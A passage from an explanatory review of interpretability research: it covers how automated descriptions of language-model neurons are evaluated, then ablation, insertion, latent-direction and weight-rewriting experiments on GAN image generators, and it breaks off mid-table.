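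Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but failed when Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the neuron's top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. If a concept covers 0.2% of inputs, doubling the labels wrongly labels another 0.2% of inputs. A random sample of 25 has only about a 5% chance of including any of these, so the score usually stays the same.

OpenAI's descriptions were scored on a similar mixture, so Oikarinen and colleagues are not surprised that Huang and colleagues found so many errors. The scores of Choi and colleagues have the same weakness. They are based on a token-by-token comparison of activations, so a vague description loses points if it wrongly predicts activity elsewhere in an excerpt. But five random excerpts will rarely reveal that a concept often occurs without activating the neuron.

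Oikarinen and colleagues separately tested whether each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on random inputs scored highest, at 0.88, but correlation on the mixed sample scored only 0.66. IoU and F1 scored 0.81.

### Larger claims from newer models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most neurons. Cammarata had worked on the GPT-2 project at OpenAI and was by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) compares his estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons interpreted in 2023.

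These percentages measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons whose activations a program could predict well from a one-sentence description, while the 2026 figure counts neurons with one main meaning, which depends on what one accepts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay sets this standard too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). The article mentions a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata regards these as related offshoots, but a description of any one would be a poor guide to the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), also warns against treating the rise as a like-for-like improvement.

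*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Another model then used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a strong result, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "politics" would probably separate passages about politicians from random ones almost as well as "politicians" would.

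They also had the agents write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it can't show that they cover everything the neurons respond to, because text written to fit a description leaves out whatever the description omits. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on generated inputs are in general biased towards descriptions that are too narrow.

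Tigges and colleagues ran a more demanding simulation test. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and they measured how much of this damage simulated activations could repair. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that the method could in principle repair. This result covers only strong activations. They argue that these matter most, because ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in each run raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. However, Choi and colleagues sometimes found that behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations too weak for their descriptions to cover.

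### What the neuron adds to the output

Even a perfect score on the five measures that pass would not measure how the neuron affects the output. NeuronEval computes each score from the neuron's activations and the concept's labels, neither of which depends on the neuron's output weights. Multiplying those weights by −1 would reverse the neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Its activations on a given text depend only on earlier layers, so they would not change, and neither would its description's score.

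*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the model that Choi and colleagues described. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" both when the model names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so someone who searched the descriptions to find out why the model wrote "John" would miss this neuron.

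A description can still help recognise text. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons by looking at the text that activates them most strongly, their descriptions and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

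Researchers can also describe a neuron from its weights, without running any text through the model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) project a neuron's weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives every token a score. They found that neurons with one coherent meaning tend to have a few tokens with extreme scores and many close to zero. Because this method uses no dataset, the choice of dataset can't create an illusion, as it did in BERT. But the weights alone don't show how strongly the neuron is active on a given text, or whether other neurons cancel its contribution.

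Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons that OpenAI had described. Even for neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions, changing the activation had little or no effect of the kind the description implied. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) cite these errors when they caution that their own language-model-written labels for groups of neurons may be inaccurate or too broad. They rely on ablation to establish what the groups do.

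## Switching GAN units off and on

To find out what units such as the tree and door units do, Bau and colleagues forced units off and on in the image generators they had dissected and measured how the images changed. The units' labels don't show this, just as descriptions of language-model neurons don't show what those neurons do.

### Two interventions on one layer

As before, r is one layer's output and x = f(r) is the finished image. The researcher chooses a set of units U and a set of positions P on the layer's grid, which can be the whole grid or a single point. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues defined two altered images:

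ablated: xₐ = f(r, with U set to 0 at P)

inserted: xᵢ = f(r, with U set to k at P)

The latent vector and every other value in r stay the same, so any difference from the original image must come from the units in U.

Setting a unit to zero is an obvious way to switch it off, but there is no natural level for switching it on. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose the "on" level, k, separately for each concept. To insert doors, they set each unit to its average activation at positions where the generator normally draws doors, weighted by how much of each position the doors cover. In their 2020 study, they instead used each unit's top-1% dissection threshold.

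### The average causal effect

To measure the result, a segmenter marks the pixels that show the concept c in both altered images. The average causal effect (ACE) of U on c is

ACE = (E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]) / E[s(x)]

where s is 1 at a pixel that shows the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is an average over latent vectors and positions. The numerator compares the images with the units on and off. The denominator is how much of the concept normally appears.

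Suppose trees cover 20% of the pixels in a generator's usual images, 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The ACE is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25, so switching the units from off to on adds 1.25 times the usual tree coverage. Dividing by the usual coverage makes rare concepts comparable with common ones. If doors usually cover 1% of pixels, 1.5% after insertion and 0.25% after ablation, the raw difference is only 1.25 percentage points, but the ACE is again 1.25.

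Very different sets of units can have the same ACE. In the tree example, ablation contributes 0.75 and insertion 0.5 to the total of 1.25. A set that raised tree cover to 45% when on and left it at 20% when off would also score 1.25, although the generator could produce its usual trees without those units. Reporting the two effects separately is therefore more informative.

The average also hides differences between images. A fall in tree cover from 20% to 5% could mean every tree shrinks to a quarter of its size, or that trees vanish from three-quarters of the images and are untouched in the rest. Someone who wants to know why a particular picture contains a tree would have to repeat the ablation on that picture.

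The segmenter is another source of error. If an ablation distorts trees so badly that the segmenter no longer recognises them, the score is the same as if the trees had disappeared. This is a real risk because the segmenter makes more mistakes on unrealistic images.

### Searching for a set of units

Most objects depend on several units, so the researcher has to choose a set. A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly to intervene on it:

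partial ablation: (1 − α)r

partial insertion: αk + (1 − α)r

For example, if a unit's value is 4, k is 10 and α is 0.5, partial ablation lowers the value to 2 and partial insertion raises it to 7. At α = 0 the unit keeps its original value in both images, and at α = 1 the interventions are the full ones. Because α varies continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 weights together to minimise

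−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalizes the overall size of the weights, with strength λ, so that the search doesn't switch on every unit.

Most positions in a church scene are of little use in the search for door units, since no door would appear in the sky, for example, whatever the weights were. Bau and colleagues therefore drew half of the training positions from places that already had a door, and half from places that had none but would gain one if all 512 units were set to k. After the search, they kept the 20 units with the highest weights and set the other weights to zero.

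Each unit's α starts at its dissection score (IoU) divided by the highest IoU in the layer, so the search isn't an independent check on those scores. Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to find the best set of units. The search rewards any change that makes the segmenter detect more trees after insertion and fewer after ablation, which could in principle include changes that only cause segmentation errors.

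Bau and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on IoU alone by ablating more and more tree units from a generator of church scenes. Ablating the units ranked highest by α had the stronger causal effect. This makes sense because IoU scores each unit separately and only by where it is active. A unit that helps draw the sky between branches might overlap well with trees but have little effect on them.

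The ACE measures the effect of the whole set of units, so a single unit in it may contribute very little. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) divided the credit among units with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added to each possible combination of the other units. For example, if either of two units is enough to draw a window, ablating only one has no effect, but each gets half the credit.

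Dixit and colleagues computed a separate value for every output pixel, using 32 faces from a small GAN with 1,987 channels. Channels in the first layer contributed to large facial features, and those in later layers to edges and textures. This agrees with the order found by dissecting Progressive GANs, but the evidence in this study comes from removing units.

Researchers can also look for groups of units without naming a concept first. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) used interventions to divide a generator's internal variables into modules that can be manipulated separately. This approach is not limited to the concepts a segmenter can label, but someone still has to work out what each module does.

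### Removing trees, windows and chairs

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the units in layer 4 of the church generator by their IoU with trees and ablated the top 20. Over 10,000 images, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Trees became fewer and smaller, while buildings and other objects stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before. The units were chosen only for their overlap with trees, and the ablation showed that they also help to produce them. However, the other 492 units in the layer can still produce almost half of the tree area without them.

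The altered image showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator computes details of the building even when a tree will hide them. But the ablation takes place in layer 4, and all the later layers run again on the altered values, so they may generate a plausible wall only once the tree signal is gone. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to look for the hidden windows in the activations of the original run.

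In a generator of conference-room images, Bau and colleagues used the α search to find 20 units for each of five kinds of object. They then switched those units off and measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared over 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs were harder to remove, and became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

The result also depended on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank, or a similar-looking object such as a painting replaced them.

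Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is easy to remove if the generator has learned that it is optional. A conference room needs chairs, but curtains are optional. They noted that building codes require windows in bedrooms, so nearly every training image of a bedroom would contain one.

A simpler explanation is that the ablated sets were all the same size. Dissection of a living-room generator found 65 units in one layer that matched sofas. If conference-room chairs depend on a similar number, ablating 20 would leave most of those units working, so the chairs would shrink but not vanish. Both explanations could be true, since a generator may well devote more units to objects it has to draw in every image. Ablating larger sets would show whether chairs eventually disappear too.

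### Adding doors to walls, trees and sky

Insertion tests whether units can produce an object where there was none. Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator and switched them on at a single grid position. In the 2020 study's 256×256 images, one position on this layer's 8×8 grid corresponds to 32×32 pixels.

Doors appeared on buildings, and their size, orientation, material and style suited the building even though the inserted values were always the same. The intervention worked especially well where there was already a window, and it made existing doors larger. It produced no door in the sky or on trees.

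In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, this time choosing units by IoU and setting them to their top-1% level. Doors were again easy to add to buildings and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one way of choosing the units or one definition of "on".

These results limit what the label "door unit" can mean. The 20 units raise the chance of a door at a given place, but the rest of the layer determines whether one appears and what it looks like. The units don't specify a door's colour or shape, because the same values led to different doors on different buildings.

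To see where the failed doors are lost, Bau and colleagues followed the effect of the insertion through the later layers, measuring how much each channel changed relative to its usual magnitude and averaging over the channels. The small change in layer 4 grew to a peak at layer 12. In the last feature layer, the change was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a talk abstract on the same work, described the door as being "vetoed by later layers".

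The measurements show how large the changes were, but not which later units prevent the door or how. Some units may actively suppress doors in the sky. Or there may be nothing to suppress, because the door signal has little effect unless it combines with a signal from a wall. Ablating sky units while inserting door units could help distinguish these possibilities. Bau and colleagues list why a door cannot appear in the sky among the questions their method doesn't answer.

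A failed insertion is also hard to interpret because the generator may never produce strong door activations in the sky on its own, in which case it was never trained to handle them. If the generator rescales its channel values, the insertion can weaken signals unrelated to doors.

The method was reliable enough on buildings for Bau and colleagues to build a painting program with it. Each brush stands for a concept, such as "dome", and a stroke switches on the 20 units with the highest IoU for that concept. When a user painted a dome over a steeple, the generator replaced the steeple and fitted the dome to the rest of the church.

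### Repairing faulty images

Some units are most active where an image looks wrong. Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 and picking out 20 units whose images had obvious visual faults, or artifacts. They then ablated all 20 units.

They measured the effect with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower for more realistic sets of images. They also asked online workers which of two images looked more realistic.

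| Units ablated | FID | Raters preferring the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

For the FID test, Bau and colleagues chose 10,000 generated images on which the artifact units were highly active, rather than a random sample. The figures therefore measure how well the repair works on images likely to need it. The average image would improve less, since setting a unit to zero does almost nothing where the unit is already close to zero.

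*On the Units of GANs* gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 after switching off random units, and raters preferred the repaired images 79.0% of the time. In both versions the FID fell by somewhat less than 40%, though from different starting points.

The comparison with random units shows that ablating an arbitrary set of 20 units isn't enough to improve the images. However, it is a weak test. The artifact units were highly active on the test images by design, while the random units were probably less active, so setting the random units to zero changed less. A better test would ablate 20 other units that were equally active on these images.

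More recent studies have used stricter controls. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) ablates channels that respond to visual illusions in an image-denoising network. It compares the effect with that of ablating 500 random sets of 140 channels, which shows how much the effect varies by chance. It also uses cross-validation, choosing the channels on some images and testing them on others.

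Artifacts were harder to remove than the first results suggested. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled images from three Progressive GANs by hand and found artifacts in 17% of church images, 39% of face images and 41% of bedroom images. They trained a classifier to recognise faulty images, used it to mark the faulty regions, and scored each unit by its IoU with those regions.

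Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units in one layer removed some faults, such as a false shadow, but left others, including a hole in a church wall and an error in texture. Each type of artifact came from several units, and the top 20 missed some of those behind the texture error. Ablating 15 units that Tousi and colleagues picked by hand removed that error. Ablating more units made a stain in one image fade, but it also degraded the trees and the church.

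This trade-off suggests that at least some of the units contribute to normal content as well as to faults. Tousi and colleagues weakened units in several successive layers instead of setting them to zero in one. Their method repaired faulty images better, lowering their FID further than single-layer ablation did in all three generators. But it altered a fifth of the units in each of those layers, so it gives a less specific explanation of what went wrong.

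Both methods rely on people to recognise artifacts. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) instead looks for units that are active only within a bounded region of the latent space. It reports that the most sharply bounded units tend to correspond to faulty parts of the image.

### The dispute over selective units in classifiers

Earlier in 2018, ablation experiments on image classifiers had raised the question of whether units with a clear meaning matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

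selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the classifier's performance fell.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This held mainly in the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

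Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance and that explanations based on them could mislead. But they measured selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as snow or wheels, and said it was unclear whether their results would extend to features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. One unit in their scene classifier was selective for beds. Ablating it lowered accuracy over all 365 classes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Since waterfalls are one of 365 classes, a loss of this size changes overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points.

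For each unit, Zhou and colleagues recorded the largest loss on any single class. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a loss of over 10 points. More selective units tended to cause larger losses, and so did units that matched a visual concept well, although that relationship was weaker.

The largest of 365 losses will usually be above zero by chance, because each class has only 200 test images. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and ablated the resulting mixtures of units. The largest losses were smaller than for single units, so the class-specific damage is not just a result of picking the largest of many noisy losses.

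The two sets of results are compatible, since Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much ablating it changed overall accuracy. But they interpreted this differently, arguing that a unit that matters greatly to a few classes is worth understanding even if removing it hardly changes the average.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues extended the class-level analysis to sets of units. They tested how well a scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes, on a balanced task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The full network's accuracy was 81.4%. Removing the four units most important for ski resorts, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, reduced this to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

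They ranked the units by the damage each one caused on the training images, then removed them in sets and measured the effect on separate images. They did not use the dissection labels to choose units, yet the top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across the layer, units that were among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores with their concepts. This is better evidence for the labels than the ski-resort example alone, which could be a lucky case.

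The GAN experiments resemble the class-level tests because they measure the effect of tree units on trees rather than on the whole image. The low correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported are therefore not evidence against the GAN experiments.

Another objection applies to both kinds of network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. The damage shows that the network uses the unit, but not that it needed to develop such a unit. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other units may do the same job.

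Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence of such substitutes in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*. For each unit, they generated an image to activate it strongly and counted how many other units in the layer were even more active on that image. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, selective units had more potential substitutes, which might explain why ablating them did little harm. The relationship did not appear in a network trained on ImageNet.

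Leavitt and Morcos tested whether classifiers need selective units by adding a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded the units' average selectivity. In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change of only two points. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the networks hadn't moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

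The need for selective units may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that these units are important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

Classifiers can thus rely on selective units after ordinary training, yet work without most of that selectivity when trained differently. The same may be true of generators. Ablation shows that one church generator uses certain units to draw trees, but another could draw equally good trees without any units that match trees. Researchers could test this by training a GAN with a similar penalty and comparing its trees with those of a GAN trained without it.

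## Latent directions, weight edits and objects a GAN never draws

Ablation and insertion change a generator's units while it produces an image. Researchers can also get a different image by changing the latent vector that goes into the generator, or change the generator itself by editing its weights. Both kinds of edit can change attributes such as age or lighting, which a segmenter can't outline.

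### Directions learned from labelled faces

No single coordinate of a latent vector is likely to control a person's age, but a direction, or weighted mixture of coordinates, might. The edit is

z′ = z + αn

where n is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction and α is the distance to move. The researcher runs the generator on z and z′ and compares the two images. The difficulty is in finding n.

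Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used a classifier to find the direction n. In their method, InterFaceGAN, a separate network scores 500,000 images from a face generator for an attribute such as glasses. They took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of their latent vectors. This classifier looks for a flat boundary between the vectors for faces with glasses and those for faces without them. The direction at right angles to the boundary is n.

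Shen and colleagues found boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses in a Progressive GAN. Each correctly classified more than 95% of the clear-cut faces in a validation set. On a much larger set of random faces, including ambiguous ones, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose.

These correlations are better evidence about causes than a match between a hidden unit's activity and the presence of trees. The latent vector is random and nothing in the generator comes before it, so sampling many latent vectors resembles a randomised experiment. When Shen and colleagues moved latent vectors along the directions, the faces turned, smiled, aged or gained glasses as expected.

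They also labelled 4,000 faulty images by hand and found a latent direction that repaired some faults. Ablating artifact units can do this too, but the latent direction doesn't identify the units that produce the faults.

Large edits are less reliable. When the latent vector was more than about five units from the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random latent vectors are this far away, so the generator has had almost no training on them.

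### Why ageing a face can add glasses

Moving along one direction often changes other attributes too. If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the glasses direction, moving a distance α along n₁ moves the latent vector by α(n₁·n₂) along n₂. In the Progressive GAN, n₁·n₂ was 0.38, so making a face two units older also moved it 0.76 units towards having glasses. The gender direction had a dot product of 0.49 with age and 0.52 with glasses, while pose and smile were nearly independent of the other attributes.

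Across the generated faces, the scores for age and glasses had a correlation of 0.35, close to the cosine similarity of 0.38 between their latent directions. The two numbers should be close, because they would be equal if each score were an exact linear function of a normally distributed latent vector. Shen and colleagues think the overlap partly reflects the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

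To age a face without adding glasses, they subtracted the part of the age direction that points towards glasses:

n₁′ = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The new direction has no component along n₂, since 0.38 − 0.38 × 1 = 0. They used the same projection to age faces without making them more masculine, and to add glasses while preserving age and gender. The projection changes only the edit, so random faces from the generator still show the correlation between age and glasses.

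The projection didn't work in StyleGAN's intermediate space, W. The age direction there also added glasses, but it was almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so the projection removed almost nothing. Two directions at nearly right angles can both affect glasses because later layers may respond to either one.

### Directions found without labels

InterFaceGAN can find a direction only for an attribute that someone has already labeled. Two other methods search for directions that cause large changes, and a person names those directions afterwards.

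The first, *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020), uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA would be pointless on z, which varies equally in all directions, so for StyleGAN, *GANSpace* applies it to many samples of the intermediate vector w. BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen class, has no w, so *GANSpace* applies PCA to the output of BigGAN's first linear layer and uses regression to find the matching directions in z.

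In all the models Härkönen and colleagues examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint came from the first 20 or so principal components. In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, they fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504. The cats kept roughly the same pose while their appearance changed. Randomising only the first eight changed the pose and kept the appearance roughly the same. Pose and appearance did not separate when they repeated the test with eight random directions, so the separation depended on using the principal components.

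Even so, many components mixed several attributes. The second component of a face model changed both head rotation and gender. StyleGAN can receive a different w at each layer, so the component could be applied to only the first three layers, which gave a purer rotation. When edits were limited to certain layers, making a car "sportier" still put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth.

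Some edits worked only on certain faces. The wrinkle direction aged adults but had no significant effect on children, so it adds wrinkles only for some latent vectors. The effect of an intervention depends on the rest of the image, as it did when doors failed to appear in the sky.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, presented the second method, SeFa, which needs no images at all. Most generators begin with a linear step, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of weights. If z moves by αn, y changes by αAn whatever the original z was. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make this change as large as possible:

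maximise ‖An‖², subject to ‖n‖ = 1

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second. For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that converts the latent vector into scales for each layer, and the researcher can choose which layers to include. In a GAN that generates cars, early layers mostly controlled rotation, middle layers shape and late layers colour.

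The size of a change in the first step is not a reliable measure of how meaningful the change in the image is. Shen and Zhou reported that SeFa found no separate direction for glasses in a Progressive GAN. Its best direction raised the glasses score by only 0.09, while raising the score for being male by 0.55 and for age by 0.46. With the help of labels, InterFaceGAN found a direction that raised the glasses score by 0.24, but it also raised the male score by 0.37, so glasses were still not fully separated from gender.

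*OptGAN* (2022), which extends such methods to generators that take text as input, argues that SeFa is nearly the same as applying PCA to the weights. This makes it more similar to GANSpace, which also uses PCA, than it looks. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, meaning that one edit changes several attributes. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components.

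### StyleGAN's channel scales

StyleGAN2 converts w into numbers called style parameters. Most of these each scale one channel by the same factor at every position in the image. Changing a coordinate of z or w affects many channels at once, so changing one of these parameters is much closer to intervening on a hidden unit.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, compared the three spaces in a StyleGAN2 model of faces. They used classifiers to score generated faces for 31 attributes, then trained other models to predict these attributes from z, w or the style parameters. They compared the spaces on disentanglement, which is high if each coordinate is informative about only one attribute, and completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

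| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The last two spaces allow almost equally accurate predictions, but the style parameters separate the attributes better. These scores only measure how well coordinates predict attributes, so Wu and colleagues also tested what individual style parameters do to the image.

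For each parameter, they computed a gradient map, which shows how strongly each part of the image would respond to a small change in that parameter. They kept the strongest parts of the map, matching the total area of a region such as the hair, and measured their overlap with that region. They called a parameter locally active if the same kind of region had the highest overlap in most of 1,000 images and the runner-up did so at most half as often. The method resembles dissection, except that the gradient measures the parameter's effect on the image.

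In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 parameters that scale feature maps (30.9%) were locally active. The share was 15.3% in a car model and 7.8% in a bedroom model. Another 3,040 parameters in the face model control the conversion to red, green and blue, and none were locally active.

A parameter scales its channel everywhere, so a local effect presumably means the channel matters mainly in that region. For example, Wu and colleagues found separate parameters for whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. Of the ten most localised parameters for each facial region, they judged between four and ten to be meaningful.

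They also searched for parameters that control a chosen attribute, such as grey hair. They took example images and expressed each style parameter as its distance from the average over all generated faces, in standard deviations. They then ranked the parameters by

θ = |mean distance| / standard deviation of the distances

A parameter that is always about three standard deviations above average in grey-haired faces will score higher than one that averages three but varies widely. Wu and colleagues ranked the parameters using 1,000 examples per attribute and checked the top 30 by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one parameter that controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked parameter did so. For the other ten attributes, including "young" and "chubby", they found none among the top 30.

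For gender, grey hair and lipstick, these edits changed other attributes less than equally strong GANSpace or InterFaceGAN edits did. This is some of the clearest evidence that individual channels can control specific attributes. But it comes mostly from faces, and about 70% of the face model's feature-map parameters had no consistent local effect. Some of those may have effects on the whole image that a search for local effects can't describe.

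### What images alone cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be guaranteed to find the true factors behind a set of images from the images alone. Suppose a generator has two independent, normally distributed inputs, z₁ for age and z₂ for pose. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

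u₁ and u₂ are also independent and normally distributed. A second generator could convert them back to z₁ and z₂ and produce exactly the same distribution of faces, so no number of generated faces would show which generator made them. But each input controls only one attribute in the first generator, while each input to the second changes both age and pose.

The theorem extends this to any model with at least two independent, continuously distributed inputs. Infinitely many transformations replace the inputs with new ones that have the same distribution but each depend on every old input. A method that uses only the images can't distinguish these versions, so it must be wrong about at least some of them.

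GANSpace and SeFa can still work, because both have access to a particular generator. SeFa would even give the same edits for the two generators in the example, because their first weight matrices differ by a rotation and the eigenvectors rotate in the same way. But the theorem does rule out a guarantee that such directions match the factors a person has in mind. GANSpace and SeFa assume that important factors cause large changes along perpendicular directions, and this assumption fails for glasses.

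Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to separate factors without labels. The random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. These models were variational autoencoders, another kind of image generator, so the experimental results may not apply to GANs, although the theorem does. In a longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they argue that researchers should state their assumptions about both the model and the data.

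Some newer GANs have such assumptions built into their design. De Mitri and colleagues describe SemanticStyleGAN, which has a separate small generator for each semantic region, with one latent code for the region's shape and another for its texture. Its discriminator also evaluates a map of the regions. The separation partly results from this design, so it is little evidence about whether an ordinary GAN would develop it.

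### Changing one rule in the weights

Latent edits and unit ablations show how a generator behaves under unusual conditions, but they don't change its weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights so that every new image would follow a different rule, such as "towers end in trees".

"Rewriting a Deep Generative Model" treats one convolutional layer as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values. The key k is the list of channel values at one position in the layer's input, and the value v is the pattern the layer produces around that position. For a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 patches, k has 512 numbers and v has 2,304. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and multiplying W by a key approximately retrieves its value: v ≈ Wk. Similar parts of different images, such as the tops of towers, tend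 to have similar keys.

To change a rule, the researcher picks a key k\*, for example a tower top, and a new value v\*, for example a treetop. The new weights W₁ must give v\* for k\*, while changing the values for all other keys as little as possible. For a purely linear layer with original weights W₀, the exact solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ is a list of numbers chosen so that W₁k\* = v\*, and C describes how the keys normally vary together. Working out Λ shows what happens to any other key k:

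W₁k = W₀k + (v\* − W₀k\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction measures how similar k is to k\*, taking the usual variation into account. It is 1 if the two are equal, so tower tops get the full change, and if it is 0 the layer's output stays the same. The edit is called rank-one because every row of the change to W is a multiple of the same vector.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k\* and found Λ by gradient descent. Larger edits use several keys and directions. In their program, a user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another and marks a few similar places where the rule should apply. An edit takes about eight seconds.

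They tested the method on 10,000 images from a StyleGAN2 model of churches, replacing domes with spires or trees. For comparison, they adjusted all the generator's weights to fit the same examples. They measured unwanted changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images.

| Edit | Method | Dome pixels correctly changed | Change elsewhere (LPIPS) |
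|---|---|---|---|
| Dome to spire | Low-rank edit | 92.0% | 0.02 |
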